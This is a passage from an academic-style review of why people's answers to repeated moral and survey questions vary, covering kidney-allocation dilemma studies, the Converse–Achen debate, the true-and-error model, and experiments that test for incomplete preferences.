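A stability of 86% means that 14% of a person's answers differ from her usual choice, whereas the 14% reversal rate in the dilemma study is how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, but two of her ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. Given how much participants varied, an average stability of 86% corresponds to a reversal rate of about 20%.

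Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They described each patient by eight features and showed six pairs twice in every session. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%. Participants were most stable on pairs in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features divided evenly. The paper introduces stability as the share of answers that deviate from the participant's usual choice, but its formula gives the share that match it. Only the formula fits the paper's stated range of 0.5 to 1, so an instability of 20% corresponds to a stability of 80%.

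### What slow answers suggest

Boerstler and colleagues found that, on the three controversial pairs, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, while answers that matched it took 9 to 10. This suggests that haste didn't cause the reversals, since hasty answers should have been quicker. Leaving out all answers that took less than nine seconds also didn't raise stability, which went from 93.1% to 92.1% across all six pairs.

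The comparison of slow and quick answers was exploratory and pooled different people's answers, so a few slow, unstable participants could have contributed to the difference. The correlation between participants' average times and their stability on each controversial pair was only −0.16. Keswani and colleagues also found a modest link between slower answers and lower stability. But their most unstable participants were quicker than another unstable group, so haste may still contribute to some people's instability.

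The amount participants had to compare does not by itself explain the instability either. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, one of the uncontroversial pairs differed in all five features, as did each controversial pair, but its stability was still 99%. Unlike in the controversial pairs, most of its features favoured the same patient.

A slow reversal suggests that the person was struggling with the case, which makes a slip less likely. It doesn't show why she was struggling, since a near-tie, a hidden answer or an open question could each slow her down. An unrelated interruption, such as a phone call, could also explain the delay.

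### Close calls and fitted weights

Both kidney teams estimated how close each choice was for each participant. They used a Bradley–Terry model, in which each patient's score is a weighted sum of features, and the logarithm of the odds of choosing patient A over patient B equals A's score minus B's. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit a participant's choices. On the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants' choices were more stable when the gap between the fitted scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43), and Keswani and colleagues also found more instability when the gap was small.

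Values that give no answer and noisy judgments of near-ties would both produce this pattern of wavering. Boerstler and colleagues raise another possibility, that a participant is indifferent between patients with similar scores and so could choose differently on different days while following the same strategy.

Indeterminate values would also produce the pattern. When A's benefit score is 9, A is determinately better than B and leads by a full point at the middle of the volunteer's permitted weights. With the original scores, the case is indeterminate and the two patients tie at that middle weight. A model that fits a single weight will therefore make the case look like a near-tie.

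Part of the correlation may also be mechanical. Suppose two participants have the same priorities, but one is more careful. On a certain pair, the careful participant chooses the patient she ranks higher 95% of the time, and the other does so 73% of the time. Their log odds are about 2.9 and 1.0. If this ratio holds across all pairs, logistic regression will give the less careful participant weights about a third as large, and her estimated gap between the two patients will shrink in proportion. Researchers who compare the participants will then find the smaller gap alongside the lower stability, but noise causes both, and neither person finds the choice closer than the other does.

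Boerstler and colleagues guarded against this by rescaling each participant's weights so that their squares add up to 1. This removes the overall shrinkage, but they fitted the weights to all the comparisons each participant saw, including the repeated pairs. If someone divides her answers evenly on a pair she sees 20 times, those answers pull the fitted gap for that pair towards zero, so the same reversals affect both variables in the correlation.

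Keswani and colleagues avoided this circularity by fitting the weights only to comparisons that they did not repeat, but they do not describe any rescaling. Their main regression has a separate term for each participant, which should absorb some of the differences in overall noise. Their correlations for individual pairs compare participants directly, without adjusting for those differences.

A cleaner analysis would take both precautions and then check whether each participant is less stable on the pairs that are closer for her. Researchers could also run the analysis on simulated participants who differ in carelessness but who each have the same error rate on every pair. Any correlation in those data would be an artefact. Even if the link between closeness and instability survives these checks, researchers could not tell from it whether the options are nearly tied or their ranking is indeterminate.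 Separating the two requires an explicit model of error or a change to the options themselves.

### Changing priorities or noisy estimates

A person's answers to the non-repeated questions can also show whether her priorities have shifted. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

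However, models fitted to a few dozen answers will differ even if the person's priorities never change. To allow for this, the researchers applied the method to simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models from different sessions with the same simulated participant agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions, 11.4 percentage points out of 20.4, may therefore come from fitting models to so few answers. The simulated participants also never slipped, and agreement would probably be lower if they occasionally did.

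Keswani and colleagues used session models to look for different ways in which people change. They split participants at the median twice, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their fitted models were, which gave four groups. They then used entropy to measure how widely each person's model spread importance across the eight features. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the importance and about 2.08 if all eight matter equally.

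| Answers | Fitted models | People | Change across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with importance spread more widely |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much each one counted |

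The researchers offer more than one explanation for each pattern. The people with stable answers may have worked out what mattered to them and so simplified their rule, or they may have tired of the task and stopped considering the other features. People who kept using many features may not have formed their preferences yet, or they may think a decision about a kidney calls for weighing everything.

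Noise could also explain some of these patterns. In a model fitted to 60 choices, random answers can make irrelevant features look important, so a wide spread of importance may result from unstable answers instead of causing them. The evidence that the last group changed its priorities includes a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the total shift in importance since the first session. That total is a sum of squared changes, so it can never fall and would rise even if each session's estimates varied randomly around fixed priorities. How much this group shifted compared with the others is more informative than the upward trend. Because the researchers divided people at the median, two participants with almost the same stability can fall into different groups.

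### Which answer should an AI system learn?

People with unstable answers are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that they trained on all participants' answers together.

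Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone chooses A 80% of the time on a certain pair, even a perfect model of her will mispredict 20% of her answers to it. The change in error over time is better evidence that priorities shifted. The researchers also trained networks on single sessions and tested them on later ones. For the most unstable group, errors increased significantly with distance from the training session in three of the four cases. Constant noise would affect all sessions equally, so it wouldn't cause this increase.

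Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average, or neither when the person's preferences change. They argue that it depends on why the person changed. If participants simplified their rule because they had learned what they cared about, the system should follow their later answers. If they were tired, it should ignore the simplification. Both explanations predict the same choices, and the researchers conclude that choice data alone, even from several sessions, do not reveal why an individual changed. They recommend also collecting people's reasons.

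People's reports of their own reasons can also be inaccurate. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Surprisingly, these ratings differed most from the fitted importance in the two groups with the most stable answers. The researchers think these people relied on few features but reported that many mattered.

Experimenters can instead introduce a possible cause of change. Rehren suggests giving participants arguments against some of their judgments between rounds, then checking whether those judgments change more than the others. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a similar design. Participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. Later they discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model that had a particular moral outlook, then judged those 20 again. Finally, they returned to judge the set alone, which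 shows whether any effect of the conversation persists. To be attributed to the conversation, the changes have to exceed those of people who had none, since 12 to 14% of verdicts in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study reversed from one week to the next anyway.

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before combining their answers. They recommend repeating items across sessions to detect "non-attitudes", answers that people with no real opinion give because the task requires one. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

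Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, which makes sense when someone rates a routine greeting differently each time. They are more cautious about preferences that people construct on the spot, because these may reflect real considerations. They concede that the two categories overlap, and distinguish them by whether the content gives people any plausible basis for a preference. On a hard moral case, an annotator may reverse her judgment because she cares a great deal about both sides. If developers discard her answers as inconsistent, the remaining data will make the question look more settled than it is.

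## Separating error from indeterminacy in repeated answers

Political scientists debated the causes of unstable answers long before researchers retested judgments about kidneys. In 1964 Philip Converse concluded that many people who reversed their answers to policy questions had no opinion on the issue. In 1975 Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and concluded that people's opinions were stable but the questions measured them badly. Each had a statistical model of how a person's answers vary, and both models also apply to moral judgments.

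### No opinion or a vague question?

Converse used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by coin toss. Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviews Converse's reasons for doubting that the rest had changed their minds. Overall support for each side hardly moved, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to offset those in the other almost exactly. People's answers also correlated about as strongly over four years as over two, although gradual changes of mind should make the four-year correlation weaker.

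Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random every time. If a share s of people have a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If 65% take the same side twice, then s is 30% and the other 70% are answering at random.

Converse used the third interview to test the model. In this model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must be guessing, so among these people the second and third answers should have a correlation of 0. People who repeated their first answer are a mixture of those with fixed opinions and guessers who happened to give the same answer twice, so their correlation should be positive but well below 1. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse predicted correlations of 0 and 0.47 and found 0.004 and 0.49. The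 model fit other questions less closely, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen 1975) proposes a model in which everyone has a true opinion p, and the recorded answer is x = p + u, where u is a random error that differs at each interview. Suppose true opinions have a variance of 4 across the population and errors have a variance of 6. Two interviews have only the true opinions in common, so the correlation between them is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. If opinions stay the same, the correlation between the first and third interviews is also 0.4. The flat correlations that Converse observed would therefore also appear if everyone had a stable opinion and answered imprecisely.

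Achen estimated that errors accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He blamed vague questions, because the size of the error differed only slightly between kinds of respondents. His model assumes that errors are unrelated to opinions, which he conceded fails at the ends of a scale, where someone who strongly agrees can only err towards the middle. He repeated the analysis with the answers collapsed into three categories, which should have made the problem worse, and got virtually identical results. With only two options, every error goes from one option to the other, so it is simpler to give each person an error rate, the probability of choosing the option she does not favour.

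The dispute is largely about whether errors come from everyone or from particular people. Converse found that people who had spontaneously raised a topic elsewhere in the interview answered questions about it much more consistently, which suggests that the questions' wording was not the main problem. Smith cites a study of adults in Illinois in which 14 to 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion. Smith also criticises the sharp line between having an attitude and having none, because some people have weak or confused views and others form a sincere opinion on the spot.

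### Considerations and averages

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They argued that most people have reasons ("considerations") on both sides of an issue and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis, then wanted cuts in June because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. If 80% of a person's considerations favour one side and she answers each time from one drawn at random, she will take that side 80% of the time and give different answers 32% of the time when asked twice. She has a stable tendency, as in Achen's model, but no single underlying opinion.

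Zaller and Feldman's evidence came from a survey with two interviews a month apart. Just after answering each question, some participants said what had gone through their minds. Depending on the issue, 50 to 59% of those whose remarks over both interviews were evenly balanced gave the same answer twice, compared with 87 to 96% of those whose remarks all favoured one side. But the evenly balanced groups had only 7 to 11 members, and people may have been justifying the answers they had just given. Someone who switches sides and defends each answer will produce balanced remarks. Other participants made their remarks before answering, and the difference among them was smaller: 54 to 63% of those with balanced remarks gave the same answer twice, compared with 73 to 88% of those with one-sided remarks. Zaller and Feldman think errors in coding the remarks explain the smaller difference.

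*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) brought measurement error back to the centre of the debate. It averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, and attributed the apparent incoherence of voters' opinions to errors on individual questions. In the example with an opinion variance of 4 and an error variance of 6, averaging ten questions that measure the same opinion with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.6 and raises the correlation between interviews from 0.4 to 4/4.6, or 0.87.

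A stable average does not show that each question has an answer, though. If the volunteer uses a different weight between 0.4 and 0.6 each time she compares two patients, her average weight over 100 comparisons will be close to 0.5 every week, even though her values don't determine whether the kidney should go to A or B. Averaging shows that her general outlook is stable, which may be what a researcher studying voters wants to know, but it removes the variation that could reveal an indeterminate case.

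### Why two or three askings are not enough

The two models are easiest to compare on a single choice between patients A and B. Suppose 18% of people reverse their answer when asked again. In the uniform-error model, a simple version of Achen's, each person favours one patient but chooses the other with probability p = 10%. The chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p), or 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. In the guessing-mixture model, which follows Converse, 64% of people never err and 36% guess between the two patients with equal probability. Half of those who guess will reverse, which also gives 18%.

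Asking a third time doesn't help. Under uniform error, the share of people who give the same answer three times is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%. Under the guessing mixture, it is also 73% (64% plus a quarter of 36%). If each person chooses A with a fixed probability p, the chance of three identical answers is 1 − 3p(1 − p), or 1 minus 1.5 times that person's reversal rate. So the third answer adds nothing to what the first two showed about how inconsistent people are.

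Converse's test has the same weakness. Half of the people who switch will switch back whatever their value of p, so a correlation of 0 among them doesn't show that they were guessing. When the two sides have equal support, the correlation among people who repeated their answer can't separate guessing from error either. A reversal rate of 35%, as on Converse's typical question, could come from 70% of people guessing or from everyone erring about 23% of the time. Both would produce a correlation of 0 among people who switched and 0.46 among people who repeated their answer. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1990) similarly argues that the three-interview data used in this debate contain too little information to test how well either model fits. Its analysis of five interviews found evidence consistent with both.

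With four askings, the models finally differ.

| Split of four answers | Uniform error: everyone errs 10% of the time | Guessing mixture: 36% guess, 64% never err |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| 3–1 | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| 2–2 | 4.9% | 13.5% |

Two As and two Bs can occur in six orders. Under uniform error, each order has a probability of 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.81%, for a total of 4.9%. Guessing produces one of these orders in 6 of 16 cases, so guessing 36% of the time gives an even split 13.5% of the time (36% × 6/16). Guessing therefore produces more even splits than occasional errors, which mostly produce a single stray answer.

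A sample of 100 people would usually be enough to tell these two models apart. Uniform error would produce about 5 even splits on average and the guessing mixture 13 or 14, and those counts typically vary by only two or three by chance. With 30 people, the expected counts are about 1.5 and 4, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

For an 18% reversal rate, these two models give the lowest and highest shares of even splits among all models in which each person has a fixed p and her answers are independent. A share near 13.5% is therefore good evidence that some people choose A about half the time. Real data will often fall between the two. For example, if 20% of people guess and the rest err about 5% of the time, the reversal rate is still 18%, but 8.7% of people split evenly.

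If the 36% chose their favoured patient 55% of the time instead of 50%, the share of even splits would fall only from 13.5% to 13.2%, so this share barely distinguishes a slight lean from a coin toss. To tell the two apart in one person by two standard errors, a researcher would need roughly 400 answers from her to the same question, and she would remember the case long before giving that many.

### Random utility and probability matching

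So far p has only described what people do. Economists often explain p with a random-utility model, in which each option has a fixed value for the person plus a random part that changes every time she chooses, and she picks the option with the higher total. If the difference between the random parts follows a logistic distribution, the model gives the Bradley–Terry formula that researchers fitted to the kidney choices. When A's fixed value exceeds B's by 2.2, she chooses A 90% of the time. With a gap of 0.2 she chooses A 55% of the time, and with no gap she chooses each option half the time.

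In this model, each option has one fixed value, so any two options are either ranked or exactly tied, and an even split always means a tie. If someone whose values are indeterminate splits her choices evenly, the model will describe her as indifferent, however well it fits.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, compare random utility with probability matching, in which someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better for her chooses A 70% of the time. Always choosing A would give her the better option 70% of the time. Matching gives it to her only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and she reverses herself 42% of the time when asked again. Matching could therefore produce reversals without any slips if there is a better option but she is unsure which it is.

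Jenke and King think that human choice itself is partly random, and that neither missing opinions nor poor questions explain most of the reversals when people answer the same question twice. In 53 online surveys, they repeated a two-option question after a few others. On average, 23% of people reversed their answer, though they had hardly had time to change their minds. In four further experiments, they improved the wording of questions from a major American election survey, but the reversal rate did not change significantly.

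They also ran eight experiments in which participants knew which option was more likely to be better. In one, participants learned that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, then voted for A or B for each of four offices. A was the better bet every time, but 45% of participants mixed their votes. The average across the eight experiments was about 50%. Some participants may have mixed their votes deliberately as a hedge, and in one experiment they divided ten votes between the candidates all at once. But the surveys with repeated questions don't have this problem, and they suggest that careful wording won't bring the noise floor close to zero.

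### The true-and-error model

The uniform-error model and the guessing mixture both assume that people never change their minds. The true-and-error model, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed for studies of risky choices, allows for changes of mind as well as errors. Birnbaum (2013) traces it to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wanted to know how many apparent reversals between two ways of evaluating lotteries to expect from error alone.

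The model requires questions to be repeated both within and across sessions, as in the kidney studies. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences can change between blocks of questions but not within one, so they attribute any reversal within a block to error.

Suppose 18% of people reverse their answer within a session and 26% give different answers in different sessions. Under the uniform-error model, which assumes everyone has the same error rate, the within-session figure implies an error rate of 10%.

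Now let d be the share of people whose underlying answer changed between sessions. People whose underlying answer stayed the same still reverse 18% of the time through error. Those whose underlying answer changed give different answers if they err in neither session or in both, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The overall rate between sessions is therefore:

0.26 = 0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d = 0.18 + 0.64d

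This gives d = 0.08/0.64, or 12.5%. That is larger than the 8-percentage-point difference between the two reversal rates because an error sometimes hides a real change.

The model also explains a pattern that independent errors can't. In some of these experiments on risky choices, a few people reversed their answers to all 20 problems from one block to the next. Even if people tossed a coin for every answer, fewer than one in a million would do this. The reversals make more sense if these people changed a general preference, such as how much risk to accept, that determined all 20 answers.

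### When the assumptions fail

The estimate of 12.5% depends on errors being independent. Suppose nobody changes her mind, but in each session 5% of people misread a patient's waiting time and choose the wrong patient as a result. If they remember the same wrong figure until the session ends, their two answers will match, and the within-session rate won't include the error. Between sessions, about 9.5% of people will seem to have changed their underlying answer. A third session can reveal the error, because about half of those people will return to their earlier answer.

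Memory has a similar effect. If half the participants remember their first answer and repeat it later in the session, the within-session rate falls from 18% to 9%. If they have forgotten it by the next session, the rate between sessions stays at 18%, and we would wrongly infer from the model that 11% of people changed. If memory is having this effect, reversals within a session should become more common as the gap between the repeats grows. Jenke and King tried different numbers of intervening questions and found no material difference, which is reassuring for their surveys. They also cite an experiment with 9,472 people in which nobody mentioned seeing a repeated question, but some may have noticed without saying so. Moral dilemmas are also probably harder to forget than lists of candidates' features.

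Error rates may also differ between the two options. People who favour A might err 5% of the time and people who favour B 20% of the time, perhaps because B's advantage is in a line that is easy to overlook. People who usually choose B will then give more stray answers. Birnbaum deals with this in *Dominance and transitivity* by giving each choice problem two error rates and asking each of 220 participants to judge every problem four times.

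Finally, error rates may differ between people, as they do in the guessing mixture. People who guess reverse half the time both within and between sessions, so the true-and-error model counts their guesses as error, not as changes of mind. If 36% of people guess and the other 64% never err, the same reversal rates of 18% within sessions and 26% between them imply that 12.5% of the people with firm answers changed them, or only 8% of the whole sample. The share of participants who reverse within both sessions can help distinguish the two possibilities. It should be 3.2% (0.18 × 0.18) under uniform error and 9% (a quarter of the 36% who guess) under the guessing mixture.

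### What random answers leave open

Suppose a study passes all these checks and finds that 36% of people choose between A and B at random. One of them might give benefit and waiting equal weight, so that both patients score 5.5 and the case is an exact tie. Another might have values that permit any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6. If every weight in that range is equally likely to guide her next answer, she will choose A whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. Their answers have the same statistical pattern, so repeating the question can't distinguish the tie from the indeterminate case, however many times it is asked. Someone with no opinion would produce the same pattern too.

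Indeterminacy doesn't have to make answers look random, either. If the permitted weights run from 0.4 to 0.52, someone who draws evenly from that range will choose B five times out of six. Her values leave the case open, but her answers look like those of someone who favours B and errs 17% of the time. If the range instead includes both 0.45 and 0.55, she might settle on one weight per session. At 0.45 on Monday, B wins by 5.65 to 5.35 both times she sees the case. At 0.55 on Thursday, A wins by the same margin. Under the true-and-error model, this counts as a change in her true preference with no error, although the values behind both answers are the same. In this model, a "true" preference is whatever stays constant during a session, which may be only a temporary way of resolving a conflict.

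Converse considered whether his random group was torn rather than indifferent or ignorant. On the question about power and housing, he found it absurd that so many people could be in "perfect and exquisite conflict" while everyone else had no doubts. That idea is less absurd for moral cases that a researcher has picked because strong considerations conflict. He also suggested rewording the question to make one side slightly easier to accept. Someone balanced between the two sides should then start to lean, while someone with no opinion would keep answering at random. Similarly, slightly improving one patient's prospects would break an exact tie, but someone whose values leave the case open might still go back and forth.

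## Telling an indeterminate comparison from a near-tie

Researchers can also apply the small improvement argument, originally a thought experiment about careers, to real choices. In a sweetening test, they take two options that a person keeps switching between, slightly improve one, and check whether she now prefers it. She should prefer the improved option if the two were nearly tied.

### The test step by step

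The researcher first finds a participant whose answers to a repeated question split about evenly. Suppose she is split between patient A, who scores 7 on benefit and 4 on waiting, and patient B, who scores 4 on benefit and 7 on waiting. The researcher then raises A's benefit score, changes nothing else, and repeats the new pair several times among other questions.

Suppose that the volunteer gives both features equal weight, so the original patients tie at 5.5, and that each comparison of the totals has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. She will choose A 50% of the time. Raising A's benefit score to 7.5 puts A ahead by 0.25, or half a standard deviation, and she will choose A 69% of the time. Raising the score to 8 puts A ahead by a full standard deviation, and she will choose A 84% of the time.

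Now suppose that her values permit any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6, and that she tosses a coin whenever neither patient leads at every permitted weight. If A's benefit score is 7.5 or 8, A still trails B at a weight of 0.4, so she tosses the coin and chooses A half the time. Once the score passes 8.5, A leads at every permitted weight and she always chooses A.

The test needs a control question in which the volunteer chooses between the improved patient A and the original. If she nearly always picks the improved version, she can see the change and it matters to her. If she doesn't, the researcher can't interpret a flat share in the main test. The volunteer could pass the control and still miss the improvement in the main test, because it is harder to notice when the two patients also differ in other ways. Asking her to recall A's score after the main question would show whether she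 missed it.

The researcher should also try improvements of several sizes, since a very small one hardly changes the answers even in a near-tie. An improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the share of answers favoring the improved option from 50% to only 54%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 69% in one person, with a difference of more than two standard errors, takes about 50 answers to each pair.

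Pooling participants avoids asking one person so often, but it can make a case look indeterminate when everyone's values settle it. If half the participants firmly favour A and half firmly favour B, a small improvement to A will change nobody's choice, and the share choosing A will stay at 50%. It helps only partly to select people who have reversed themselves once, because people with firm preferences sometimes reverse by mistake. Suppose everyone errs 10% of the time, which puts each person about 1.28 standard deviations from a tie. After A improves by half a standard deviation, its supporters choose it 96% of the time and supporters of B choose it 22% of the time. The average is 59%, and a researcher who expected the 69% that ties would produce might wrongly conclude that the case is indeterminate for some participants.

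### How a random ranking imitates noise

The flat line depends on the volunteer tossing a coin. She might instead settle each question by adopting one admissible ranking at random. Suppose that A's lead over B is spread evenly from −1 to 1 across the rankings she might adopt. Improving A by 0.5 shifts the range to −0.5 to 1.5. Three quarters of that range is above zero, so she chooses A 75% of the time. An improvement of 0.25 gives 62.5%, and an improvement of 1 gives 100%. The share of times she chooses A rises gradually, as it would with noise.

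The resemblance is almost exact in the kidney example. The table compares the three processes, using the same error and range of weights as before.

| A's benefit score | Exact tie, with noise | Indeterminate, settled by a coin | Indeterminate, settled by a random permitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| 8 | 84% | 50% | 86% |
| 9 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

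No realistic study could tell the second column from the last, because a few mistakes would hide the differences. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, formally models people who try to complete their incomplete preferences, and suggests that the model could explain the choice probabilities that economists usually attribute to random utility.

If the share stays flat, the sweetening test can therefore count against a near-tie, but a smooth rise doesn't count against indeterminacy. The share may also stay flat because some people treat any two patients as equal when their totals are close enough, which economists call a thick indifference curve. The control won't always identify these people, because someone can ignore a small overall difference after weighing two features and still notice a change in one feature.

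In *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006), the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok state the idea behind the test more generally. Suppose a person is willing to choose either of two options. She is indifferent if replacing one with the other never changes what else she would be willing to choose from any set. She is indecisive if the replacement does change this when some third option is available. The improved patient A is such an option for the volunteer, because she would never choose the original A over the improved one but would still be willing to choose B.

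This definition concerns every option a person would be willing to choose, but a single answer reveals only one. Repeating the question may reveal that they would choose either A or B, but one of the answers could be a mistake. Other experiments therefore let people do something other than choose A or B.

### Paying to postpone

*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan 2005) assumes that someone is indecisive between two options if and only if she would strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now. To test for indecisiveness, Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited people for two sessions and offered them choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit in the first session or wait for the second. Someone who was merely indifferent might also wait if she lost nothing by it, so the experimenters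 added a small bonus for committing.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in the 2006 version. A participant could keep both the lottery and the cash available for a week, or commit to a version of one of them with slightly higher prizes. If she kept both available when she could have had a better version of either, the experimenters inferred that she couldn't rank them. The design combines a sweetening test with a chance to opt out.

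Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004), in *Are preferences incomplete?*, found some incompleteness in two thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory. Their measure of incompleteness, which is 0 for someone who can rank everything, averaged about 17%. In their later experiment, reported in *Are preferences complete?* (2006), they also found significant incompleteness when postponing had a small cost.

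The main rival explanation is that people expect to know their own preferences better next week. Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to value the lottery next week at €1 more than the cash or €1 less. If she waits, she can take whichever she prefers, which is worth 50 cents more on average than committing to either now. She should therefore turn down a 20-cent bonus for choosing now, even if her preferences are complete on both days. Postponement is evidence of indecisiveness only under Danan's assumption about why people wait, and a participant who has a preference but does not yet know it would also have a reason to wait.

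### Handing the choice to chance

In *Stochastic Choice and Deliberate Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same two lotteries several times in a row, telling them in advance that the question would repeat. Most people still varied their answers, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that participants were also often willing to pay a small amount to have a random device choose for them. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often take varying answers to repeated choices as evidence against stable and complete preferences. But people may instead vary their answers deliberately because they want a mixture of the two options.

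People might choose a mix of two lotteries as a hedge. On the standard theory of choice under risk, a 50–50 mix is never better than both lotteries, but some other theories allow a person with complete preferences to like the mix best. In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva let people set the probability of receiving each lottery in steps of 0.1, and many chose to mix across a wide range of prizes. They thought this might be a sign of incomplete preferences but acknowledged that they couldn't formally distinguish that explanation from those other theories.

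In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) designed their experiment so that people with complete preferences would have little reason to randomize more than once. Participants faced 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing their own colour. They knew the contents of the first urn, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. The second urn stayed the same, and nobody in the room knew how many balls of each colour it held. In each choice, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

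Suppose a participant gives the second urn a 40% chance of paying out. She should be indifferent only when the first urn also offers 40%, and should pick an urn in the other 20 choices. A participant who can only narrow the chance to between 33% and 47% will be unable to rank the urns when the first offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and might use the random device for those three choices.

Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 participants after excluding 20 who had made a plainly inferior choice in the first or last row. Of these, 48% used the random device at least twice. To check whether small differences between options were enough to cause this, the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50 for another group, and 90% of that group used the device at most once. Slips or thick indifference curves are therefore unlikely to explain the first result. The low use in the second group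 also counts against regret avoidance as an explanation, because people who use a random device to escape responsibility for a bad outcome should also use it when the alternative is a sure payment.

A third group faced a version of the sweetening test, in which the prize for the unknown urn rose by a third, to €20. If a participant values money in proportion to its amount, her open range of 33% to 47% should become 44% to 63%, and she should use the random device when the known urn offers 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%. The larger prize should move the range upwards and widen it, but not close it. About 60% of this group used the device at least twice, and the group used it significantly more often than the first group when the known urn offered 55% or 60%. Average use was also higher, at 2.6 choices compared with 2.1, but this difference was not statistically significant.

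*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of the study, again reports that about half of participants made choices that fit incomplete preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a follow-up in which using the random device cost a small amount. Among those who used it more than once, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Someone who can't rank two options has no particular reason to pay for a mixture of them, so the people who always paid probably valued randomization itself.

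In their postponement experiments, Danan and Ziegelmeyer found incompleteness when people compared lotteries with sure amounts, but Cettolin and Riedl found almost none in the same kind of comparison, so the two methods don't measure the same thing. People who postpone may be waiting to learn something about themselves, which a random device can't offer. Cettolin and Riedl's steps of five balls may also have been too coarse to reveal a narrow open range.

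A more basic problem with treating the urn results as evidence about values is that the participants didn't know a relevant fact. The unknown urn contains a definite number of red balls, and they could have ranked the urns if they had known it. A volunteer who still can't choose between patients A and B after learning everything about both has no such fact left to learn, although she might press the same button.

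### Declining to rank or choose

A simpler method is to let people say that they have no ranking, but it is hard to give them a reason to say so only when it is true. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank gambles, estimated their preferences from the rankings, and based payments on the estimates. About 40% of participants expressed some incompleteness, but infrequently. People with precise beliefs about the odds expressed about as much incompleteness as people with imprecise beliefs, so uncertainty about facts doesn't seem to be the main cause.

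Nielsen and Rigotti saw more inconsistency when they forced people to choose, and they found indirect signs of incompleteness in up to 98% of participants. The 98% figure may overstate incompleteness, because inconsistency can also come from error, which affects almost everyone. The 40% figure could be too high, because some people may have left gambles unranked to save effort, or too low, because others may have ranked gambles they couldn't compare simply because ranking was the task.

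Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied choices between ordinary goods and charged participants for not choosing. Participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets, each with some advantage over the others on its menu. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each person, who then had to choose from it. One person in four won the headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 of a £7 allowance in the first experiment and 50p of an £8 allowance in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

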